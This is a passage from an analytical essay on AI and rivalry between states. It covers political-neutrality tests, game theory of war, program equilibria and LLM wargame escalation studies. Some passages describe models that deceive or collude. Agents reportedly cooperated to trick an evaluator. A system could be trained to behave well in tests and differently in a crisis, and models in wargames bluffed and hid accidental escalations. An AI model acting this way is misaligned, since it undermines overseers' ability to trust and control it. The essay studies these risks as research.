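| Output | Reasonable pluralism | The model sets out all reasonable positions | Someone has to decide what is reasonable; answers get long and may flatter weak arguments |
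| Output | Output transparency | The model takes a position and labels it as biased | The answer can still sway or harm people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | Every user gets the same answer | The model ignores users' circumstances, and the answer may itself be slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | Each user gets an answer that matches their own leaning | People hear what they already believe, and personalising models takes computing power |
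| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known leanings and their likely sources | Users who know about a bias can still be influenced by it |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | People choose among systems with different leanings | Answers contradict each other, and some of the systems may be unsafe |

A developer cannot use all of these at once, because uniform neutrality gives the students in Shanghai and Taipei the same answer, while reflective neutrality gives them different ones. Even refusal can create a bias if the model refuses only one side's requests. The Qwen models did roughly this when they rejected a story for one country and accepted it for the other.

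Fisher and colleagues formally define each technique. For uniform neutrality, they write *M*(*x*|*K*) ≈ *M*(*x*|*L*), meaning that the model *M* should answer question *x* about the same way whether it has information *K* or *L* about the user. This is difficult to achieve across languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimated models' "neutral point" on 14 topics in 16 languages and found that it moved with the language of the prompt. The widest gap was between Arabic and Japanese on democracy. Developers who check a model's balance only in English therefore cannot assume it will hold in Mandarin.

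The definition of neutrality through diversity has a different weakness. It requires the variance of the systems' answers to exceed some threshold, but variance measures only how far apart the answers are. On a scale from -100 (Taipei's view) to +100 (Beijing's view), scores of 10, 50 and 90 have the same variance as scores of -40, 0 and 40, even though the first three all lean towards Beijing.

The researchers also looked at which techniques models already used. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o set out several viewpoints 99 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent of its answers. The researchers had decided that questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights needed a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was often more cautious, listing several viewpoints 69 per cent of the time and avoiding the question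 another 17 per cent. That decision is itself a position in the rivalry between blocs, since Beijing and Washington disagree about how some of those rights apply.

GPT-4o came closest to the behaviour the researchers wanted, but it also classified the answers, and human agreement was only 75 per cent in a check of a small sample. All these models are well out of date. The test is more useful for showing that researchers can measure the techniques than for ranking the models.

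### What the developers test

AI companies test their models for political balance, but mostly on American domestic politics. In November 2025, Anthropic published a method that gives a model paired requests from opposing political viewpoints and scores whether it handles both with equal care. A model scores badly if it writes a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the other. This is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment, because it compares the help each side gets without measuring who ends up persuaded.

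Most of the models did well. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, two Claude models scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. In a later update, Anthropic reported 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic designed this test and used a Claude model to grade it, so the company also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked, so even the choice of grader involves a judgement about what equal treatment means.

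OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction", but it measures bias along a liberal-conservative axis. Its test uses around 500 prompts on 100 topics. OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT answers show political bias, but The Decoder reports that the company acknowledges developing the test mainly for English and the United States.

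A model could pass both tests by writing equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage and still treat Beijing and Washington very differently. Independent researchers have started to test for this. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on 24 issues, including whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar in 2017, and repeats 18 of them in a relevant local language. The country swaps that Abboud and colleagues used are even closer to what companies would need, and a company could add them to its existing tests fairly easily. Until companies do so, a high score on American politics is weak evidence that a model treats rival countries evenly.

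### Governments that want something else

Developers must also satisfy governments, and none of the main government policies on AI's political content requires neutrality between countries. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require companies offering AI services to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values". They also ban content that damages the country's image or undermines national unity.

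In 2024, Chinese regulators set refusal rates for AI models in technical requirements that became a national standard the following year. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and heroes. To comply, a model therefore has to discuss politics and give acceptable answers rather than avoid the subject altogether.

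In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology that models should not promote is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued instructions for writing the requirement into contracts. The order applies to government purchases, but a company that wants federal business may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic was publicising its even-handedness work as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

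The order concerns neutrality between American political camps. On the day it was issued, the administration published an AI Action Plan that called for leading AI models to protect "American values" and for officials to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party positions. A model could satisfy Republicans and Democrats equally and still side with America against China, because the two parties often agree about China.

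Many other governments are paying for their own models, which they call sovereign AI. They want to depend less on foreign suppliers, get better results in their own languages, and sometimes control how a model describes their history. India is funding the start-up Sarvam, and two Swiss public universities released a model called Apertus in 2025.

A national model may still depend on technology from one of the rival blocs. South Korea's government set up a competition to build a national model, and in January 2026 it eliminated the internet company Naver, whose entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme, by contrast, built a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen, after earlier using Meta's Llama. If Qwen's leaning towards China remains after such adaptation, a government could end up funding a national model that favours another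 country. Developers could check for this by running the country-swap tests on the original and adapted versions.

### One shared system or many?

Rival powers could in principle share one AI system that both trusted, instead of building separate ones. It might mediate between them, and there is some evidence that language models can mediate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Science*, 2024) had groups of people in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A model read their opinions and drafted a statement that the group might accept, and participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The lead is modest, and the participants were citizens discussing domestic policy, whereas diplomats have instructions from their governments and may have reasons to hide what they would settle for.

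A shared system might be more useful for verification. Suppose two governments agree to limit the size of the AI models they train, but neither will let the other's inspectors read its computer logs. They could choose a model together and run it on machines that both have examined. The model would read the logs, report only whether each side had kept to the limit, and then have its memory wiped. This is an advantage over human inspectors, who cannot forget what they have seen.

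Such a system would avoid Raz's problem because the two governments would set the baseline themselves in their agreement. They would not need to share deeper values either. Patten points out that states often have partisan reasons for being neutral. The United States, for example, might stay out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway just to keep its friendship with Sweden. Similarly, China and the United States could each want an impartial inspector because each expects the other to cheat.

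The technical obstacle is that nobody can yet read a model's weights well enough to rule out a hidden preference, and whoever trained the model might have planted one. An accidental flaw would be nearly as bad. DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned Tibet, and an AI inspector with a similar weakness could misread one side's logs even if nobody intended it to.

Another objection is political. Systems described as neutral tend to carry the assumptions of whoever is dominant. Rystrøm tested this on Delphi, a model that researchers in Seattle trained on many people's moral judgements so that it would reflect common opinion. He compared its answers on American social issues with those of millions of visitors to a website that matches people with political parties. For each question, he measured the gap between Delphi's answer and the share of each group that answered yes. The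 gap for Democrats was about 11 percentage points smaller than the gap for respondents as a whole, and the gap for Republicans was about 14 points larger. Delphi sounded no less certain on divisive questions than on ones where most people agreed.

Delphi is an old model, and the website's visitors are not a representative sample. But the problem would probably be worse between countries, since both Chinese and American models already give moral answers closer to those of Americans. The bias can also be hard to see. Chupilkin writes that a formally neutral evaluation may contain "an implicit theory of trust and threat", such as an assumption that Chinese involvement in a customs system is a risk and American involvement is not.

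People who find this convincing often prefer many national systems to a single shared one. An official in Kazakhstan could ask American, Chinese and French models the same question and compare the answers. No single company or government would then decide what counts as neutral.

The comparison only works if people can access the other systems and choose to use them. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and foreign services operating there must follow Beijing's content rules. When each population mostly uses its own government's preferred models, diversity becomes reflective neutrality on a national scale. That may be fair to the governments, since each gets a system that favors it, but it makes their citizens less likely to learn why the other side disagrees.

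For everyday information, I expect a mix of accessible systems to be safer than one official account, because users can catch at least some errors by comparing the systems' answers.

 Verification needs the opposite arrangement, since two inspectors that each favoured their own side would only reproduce the dispute.

### What a system says and what it does

A model can describe the dispute over the reef fairly to a student and then help one of the navies plan an ambush there. The tests described so far measure whether a system is neutral in what it says, but for a military system, whom it helps matters more.

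Raz distinguished between narrow and comprehensive neutrality. Narrow neutrality means helping the parties equally with things they want only because of the conflict, such as weapons, while comprehensive neutrality extends this to everything relevant to the conflict, including food. By either standard, a company that sells targeting software to only one of the two navies has taken a side, even if its model writes balanced essays. If it sells that navy only payroll software, it is still neutral in the narrow sense. This distinction is harder to apply to language models, because the same model can process payroll and rank targets.

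The government rules on political content barely apply to this kind of work. Trump's order allows exceptions for national security systems, and China's measures cover services for the public. Neither government has much reason to extend them. An admiral who suspects that a system might refuse to help in the first hour of a war will choose a less capable one that follows orders, especially if the rival's system would not refuse. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the military use of its models suggests that even restrictions unrelated to neutrality can be unwelcome.

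But an admiral who needs a system to be loyal in its goals does not need it to be biased about facts. If the system at the reef labels the same turn differently depending on the ship's flag, it may be giving its own commander bad information. Some difference could be justified, since a rival's ships may be more likely to attack. The navy could check by replaying recorded encounters with the flags swapped and comparing the change in the labels with how often each country's ships had turned out to be hostile. This check would be worth doing even if the navy did not care about being fair to the other side.

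## Would machines serving rival states have reason to fight, or to settle?

Suppose each navy at the reef had AI systems that faithfully pursued its state's goals and were accurate about facts. They would usually have reason to settle, because war destroys part of what the two states want. They would have reason to fight if one side held information that it could not safely share, or if neither could trust the other to keep a bargain. Greater intelligence does not by itself remove either problem.

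### The settlement both sides should prefer

This way of thinking about war comes mainly from the political scientist James Fearon. War always harms both sides, so in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) he asked why two rational governments would not agree on a settlement beforehand.

Suppose states A and B both want the fishing and gas around the reef, which together are worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6. Whoever wins, the fighting leaves A worse off by 0.1 and B by 0.15, in the same units. So A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better for both than fighting.

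This set of splits is the bargaining range. If *p* is A's chance of winning and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so its width is the total cost of the war. Anything that lowers these costs narrows the range. If drones replaced sailors and halved both sides' costs, it would shrink to between 0.55 and 0.675. A deal would still be possible, but the negotiators would have less room for error.

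Fearon's argument treats each state as a single actor, so it leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens bear its burdens, though he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. A machine that loyally served such a leader might recommend a war that was bad for the country.

The argument also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Governments can share revenue from territory, pay each other, or trade one issue for another, though they often call territory indivisible. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. Two states could toss a coin for the reef and both avoid the damage of fighting, if each could rely on the other to accept losing.

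### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B then expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from a war and will accept no split that gives A more than 0.45. A still insists on at least 0.5, so there is no bargaining range. This happens whenever the gap between their estimates of A's chance (here 0.3) is larger than the total cost of the war (0.25).

Two fully rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war. Fearon therefore looked for information that one side has and cannot reveal, and found an example in the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately, partly because it had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Japan was willing to compromise, but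 it could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength and revealing the plan of attack would have ruined it.

AI could help with part of this problem. Fearon suspected that leaders disagree about their chances of winning more often because war is hard to predict than because of secrets. He knew of no clear case in which a government took its opponent's firmness in a crisis as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger. If he was right, systems that weigh the evidence more carefully could bring the two sides' estimates closer together. This could help even if the estimates were inaccurate. If both navies' systems wrongly put A's chance at 0.5, both sides would still prefer many possible splits to war.

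But the two sides also have to estimate the strength of their AI, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles. One side may also have broken into the other's networks. The victim would then overrate its chances, and the intruder could not correct the mistake without losing its advantage, just as Japan could not.

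AI may also make bluffing easier. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models reasoned about their own credibility and sometimes signalled one thing and did another. A rival that expected this would ignore both threats and reassurances. Governments would then have to show their resolve by doing something that demands real sacrifice, such as mobilising troops, which can start a war.

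### A bargain that will not last

Two states can agree about their chances and still fight. Suppose the reef yields 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. As before, fighting loses A 0.1 and B 0.15, and these losses occur only once. If B fights in the first period, B can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.15 = 3.85 and A can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.1 = 5.9. A deal that gave A 6 and B 4 over the ten periods would be better for both.

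Now suppose both sides know that A's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 after the first period, because its military AI is improving faster. A could then expect 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.0 from a war over the remaining nine periods, so it would accept nothing less. That leaves B at most 1.0. Even if A gave B everything in the first period, B would get at most 2.0 from peace, which is less than it could expect from attacking at once.

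A would gladly promise to take only 6, but nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. B attacks because it expects a much worse peace later, not because it fears that A will attack. With these numbers, B would rather fight if A's chance of winning were going to rise above about 0.69, so a fairly modest shift is enough to make B attack.

Fearon saw some of this logic in the events of 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back in the Balkans once it was stronger. He did not think this fear caused the war by itself, but it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

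AI could shift power faster than railways or army reforms did. Rendall and colleagues discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research and so speed up their own improvement. They also give reasons to doubt that a rival would go to war to prevent it. Policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over computer research. (Sabotage of a rival's AI projects would be less drastic.)

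Nuclear weapons change this calculation because they make war so destructive. If war did 4 units of damage to each side in the example above, B could expect nothing from fighting in the first period and would do better to take that period's yield and then give up everything. In a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. If so, even a very fast shift in AI would probably not make a major war worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, because the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

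In the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. If she is right, faster progress could make the world safer. The ten-period example suggests the opposite, because a faster shift gives the declining side more reason to strike. Both effects could be real, since her argument concerns information and the example concerns commitment, but I know of no evidence about which is larger.

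A first-strike advantage causes a similar difficulty. Suppose A wins the reef with probability 0.7 if it attacks first, but only 0.5 if B does. A now needs at least 0.6 of the reef to leave B alone, while B will tolerate A having at most 0.65. The range of splits that both accept has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.05. If the two probabilities differed by more than 0.25, no peaceful split would be stable. Fearon doubts that states have often faced that extreme case, because they usually lived in peace with the same weapons before they fought. Cyberattacks that work only by surprise could bring states closer to it.

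### New ways to keep a promise

If A's problem is that it cannot bind its future self, AI might offer new ways to do so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could promise this publicly, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. It could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Or it could take steps that would make an attack difficult or impossible, although some of these depend on technology that does not exist.

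Patell and Guest see two main difficulties. A penalty that looks large to a country today may look trivial once that country is far stronger. And when the time comes to keep a promise, the people who made it may want different things or may no longer be the ones deciding.

They also argue that a rival may not need complete assurance, because it will be unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance. The ten-period example illustrates how much assurance B needs, and why it needs less when war is more harmful. Suppose A offers B a total of 4, including everything in the first period. If A keeps its word, B gets 4, and if A breaks it, B gets at most 2. Fighting is worth 3.85, so B should accept only if it thinks there is at least a 93 per cent chance that A will keep its word. If B's loss from war were 1 instead of 0.15, an even chance would be enough.

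### Programs that read each other

Programs can make a kind of commitment that people cannot, because one program can read another's code before deciding what to do. Game theorists usually explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the other scores 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two rational players get 1 each when they could have had 3.

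Each player could instead submit a program that receives the other's code. One simple program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both score 3. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and scores at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. A stable pair like this is called a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces this program through four works published between 1984 and 2004.

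The program is fragile, since it would defect against a copy of itself with one extra space in the code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a more flexible program. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and cooperates only if the other does. Without that small probability, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

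Another program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, confirm an earlier result that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other first. The logician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of that existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists.

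Language models can already take part in games like this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers had removed the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they had scrambled every name in the code. In a second experiment, models wrote programs for each other to read. Models instructed to deceive sometimes wrote feints into their code, but did not score much better than their opponents.

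Two states could in principle use this to escape the commitment problem, but their armed forces have good reason not to show each other their code. A navy that published its missile defence program would help its rival get past its defences. Japan faced a similar difficulty in 1904. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reports Coe and Vaynman's argument that this conflict between openness and secrecy is a primary reason arms control treaties fail.

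Publishing the code would also not be enough, because the rival would have to know that the published program was the one running. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in which the players do not randomise are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

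A modern AI system is close to this case, since a rival cannot rule out a hidden preference by reading the system's weights and would have to test it from outside. A developer could train a system to behave well in tests and differently in a crisis, as long as the system could tell the two apart. The idea looks more promising for small, simple programs. For example, both navies could publish the rule that keeps their patrol drones a certain distance apart, but each would still need a way to check that the other's drones were running it.

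### How readily models cooperate

Few encounters between states happen only once; patrols meet again the next week, and network intruders return. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which produced nearly 32,000 decisions from language models, each with a short explanation. The models played each other and traditional strategies such as Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. After each of five phases, successful players multiplied and unsuccessful ones died out.

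The researchers varied the chance that a match would end after each round. A player has more to lose from betraying an opponent it will probably meet again. With these scores, two players who would never forgive a betrayal have reason to keep cooperating only if the chance of another round is at least 50 per cent. The table gives the percentage of moves on which the newer models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
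|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 | did not play |
| 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 | did not play |
| 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 | did not play |
| 10%, with language models as most of the players | 92.5 | 95.7 | 95.8 |

When another round was unlikely, Google's Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated even more. Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and OpenAI's model died out. In the last tournament in the table, when an opponent had just exploited it, Anthropic's Claude cooperated again 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for OpenAI's model and 9 per cent for Gemini.

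This is good evidence that models given the same instructions can differ a lot in how readily they cooperate. It is weaker evidence about any particular company, because the researchers ran each tournament only once and the models were small and are now old. All three companies are American, so the results do not show whether models from rival blocs would treat each other worse.

The results do suggest a problem for governments choosing a system. Payne and Alloui-Cros write that they would pick Gemini to act for them in uncertain times, because it adapted best. A defence ministry might reason the same way, and its rival might follow. Gemini was the most ruthless model in short matches, but it cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time when most of its opponents were language models and another round was likely. Two such systems might cooperate at the reef in an ordinary week, then stop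 once each predicted that the other's government would break off relations.

Another limitation of the tournaments is that a player who loses a round can retaliate in the next, while a state that loses its command network or government may not be able to. Fearon argues that repetition cannot sustain cooperation when one betrayal may eliminate the victim. The tournament results therefore apply more to patrols and minor cyberattacks than to a decision to start a major war.

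### When the machines have aims of their own

The argument so far assumes that AI systems want whatever their governments want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems with their own goals and roughly human levels of power. He argues that both of Fearon's causes of war would be unusually strong between such systems and humanity. AI capabilities are hard to measure, people and machines may interpret the same evidence differently, and people may assume that machines will always obey. AI systems may also improve suddenly, so neither side could rely on a bargain made today.

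Goldstein adds that the two sides might be unable to keep a war limited. Human enemies often stop at obvious lines, such as a coast, a border or the use of nuclear weapons, without negotiating them. In one of his examples, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if the other is more likely than not to do the same. Shared lines help create that expectation, but AI systems may have no cities, territory or civilians for the other side to spare in return.

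Much of this carries over to AI systems that serve states. Their capabilities are just as hard to measure, and a sudden improvement would strengthen the state that owns them. The two sides may differ less in how they interpret evidence, since Chinese and American models are trained on overlapping text and sometimes on each other's outputs. A lack of clear dividing lines matters much less, because China and the United States both have cities and borders. It could still be a problem in cyber conflict, where an intrusion to gather information can look like preparation for an attack.

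The remedies carry over less well. In work with the legal scholar Peter Salib, Goldstein has suggested giving AI systems property and contract rights, so that they would gain from trading with people and lose from fighting them. This would do little to restrain a system that cared only about its government's interests. (In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein and Salib turn to the rivalry between states and ask whether AGI could break the deterrence that has kept the superpowers from total war.)

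Another of Goldstein's proposals could make conflict between states worse. He suggests giving each AI system a strong national identity, so that it would identify with an existing country and not with other AI systems. That would make a joint revolt against humanity less likely, but it could also give the systems of rival blocs the antagonistic dispositions that people fear.

### Could the machines make common cause?

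Goldstein's proposal responds to the danger in *Colossus*, where the American and Soviet computers join forces against both governments. The argument for taking that danger seriously is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less risk of being switched off, so two machines with quite different goals might both gain from weakening human control. If they were also better than people at reading each other's code, they might trust each other when their owners could not.

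To collude against both governments, the machines would need aims that conflict with their owners' orders. They would also need to communicate undetected, or at least predict each other's behavior. And they would have to prefer sharing power to competing for it, though the same reasoning that makes each want more resources also makes the other a rival. Fearon's theory applies to them as well, because a machine that helped overthrow both governments would have to worry that its partner would be stronger afterward and break their agreement.

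Some recent evidence shows AI agents working together against the people overseeing them. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on incidents in 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents cooperated to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. But these agents were pursuing a shared goal, and their situation was very different from that of two military systems with rival owners, separate networks and opposing orders.

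In experiments with simple programs, Duclaux and colleagues found that cooperation became more common as the programs learned more about each other. They used the prisoner's dilemma to represent collusion, with "defecting" meaning that a machine reported the other to its overseers. Governments could discourage collusion by rewarding a system for reporting any approach from the rival's machine, and by limiting what the two machines could learn about each other. Such limits would be less effective if both governments used the same open model, because each machine would already have a copy of most of the other.

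But openness also helps loyal machines reach a settlement. If two governments let their systems inspect each other so that they can trust a deal over the reef, they also make it easier for disloyal systems to trust each other. Each government could at least check the terms. In the first example, a loyal machine working for B would never agree to give A more than 0.75. But a split within the range would not show whether the machines had agreed on anything else.

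## When AI models play rival states or advise them in a crisis, do they escalate?

Language models that play the leaders of rival states usually escalate, and in the best-known experiment no model ever made a concession. When researchers instead ask models for advice on a single decision, the advice depends heavily on how the test is set up. In the largest such test, models almost never recommended using nuclear weapons but fairly often suggested threatening to use them. In a smaller test, which made a nuclear launch the surest way to win, several models launched nearly every time. Researchers disagree about how much of the escalation comes from the models and how much from the rules of the games. The answer is directly relevant to the third claim, that the interaction of rival AI systems would make a conflict worse.

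### The first games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models play eight invented countries with different histories and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear strike. A language model then described the consequences, which the countries read before choosing again.

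All five models tested escalated. The countries they played tended to build up arms in response to each other, sudden escalations were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out. In each game a single model played all eight countries, so the arms races cannot have come from rival models each favouring its own side. They look more like the result of countries reacting to each other, although the goals the researchers assigned also set some countries against others.

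GPT-4-Base escalated the most of the five models. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that it was also the only one not trained on human feedback. This suggests that post-training restrained the other models, but a single model is weak evidence.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario without nuclear options. They found that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affected those responses considerably. Later accounts sometimes omit the "can be". *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared six models with human results in four crises, and its findings are more reassuring. The models chose much as people had at first and diverged in later rounds, but they mostly gave cooperative reasons for their choices.

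### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the experiment that made headlines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers, which Payne based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes that he wanted to know both what the models decided and why.

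On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne had placed these on a numbered ladder, but the models saw only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two rungs, and a large enough lead ended the game.

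The table shows the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given part of the ladder or went beyond it.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat against cities | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

Signalling starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration, and tactical use starts with a strike on a military target. Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game. The other two times, GPT-5.2 reached it when random accidents in the simulation turned a lesser nuclear action into an all-out attack.

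Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of these games, which is the figure in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, which supports the popular claim that AI used nuclear weapons in that share of them.

But that second figure counts every game in which a model reached the rung for a tactical strike or higher, and two of the higher rungs are only threats to destroy cities. The appendix mentions three occasions when a model made such a threat though neither side had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with actual use could therefore be as low as 17 in 21, or 81 per cent. That is still very high, given that no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

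The models never chose any of the eight conciliatory actions on the ladder, not even symbolic gestures of restraint. Their mildest choice, made about 7 per cent of the time, was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis. Only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that" led the opponent to step down on the next turn.

The result also depended on which models played each other. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran all 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same crisis, the game lasted 16 turns and escalated to threats against cities. A navy that tested its system against a copy of that system might therefore learn very little about how it would behave against a rival's system.

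### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between games. Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of those it played against other models, and it reached the rung for tactical nuclear use in only one of its six appearances (a game against itself counts as two). The other twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. In those games, GPT-5.2 reached that rung every time and won six of eight. On the last turn of one contest over minerals, it wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

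GPT-5.2's opponents had often concluded from its earlier turns that it was bluffing. Before the final turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2 rarely carried out its threats and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. A defence ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises might likewise have underestimated how far it would escalate as an adviser.

But the deadline may not be the whole reason. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. The scenarios with deadlines included the most frightening ones, in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack or overthrow the government.

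The experiment's simulated accidents are its closest parallel to the night at the reef. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the model that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling the other side, and they could make a public statement every turn, but no model said that an escalation had been unintended. Some wrote privately that the accident made them look usefully unpredictable. Opponents took the accidents as evidence of an aggressive character.

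Human governments also misread accidents and sometimes hide them. But a government that let models like these handle its crisis messages would lose one of the easiest ways to calm a crisis, which is to admit a mistake quickly.

In a much simpler game, some models needed little provocation to attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models repeatedly faced a security dilemma in which either could attack. When they went to war, they nearly always did so immediately, after an average of 0.02 peaceful periods. Both sides attacked simultaneously in about half of these wars, and models often justified attacking by saying the other side might strike first. Letting the models send messages shifted their reasoning towards trust and reciprocity, but the wars that still happened began just as early. Models differed widely in how often they went to war.

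### What the rules rewarded

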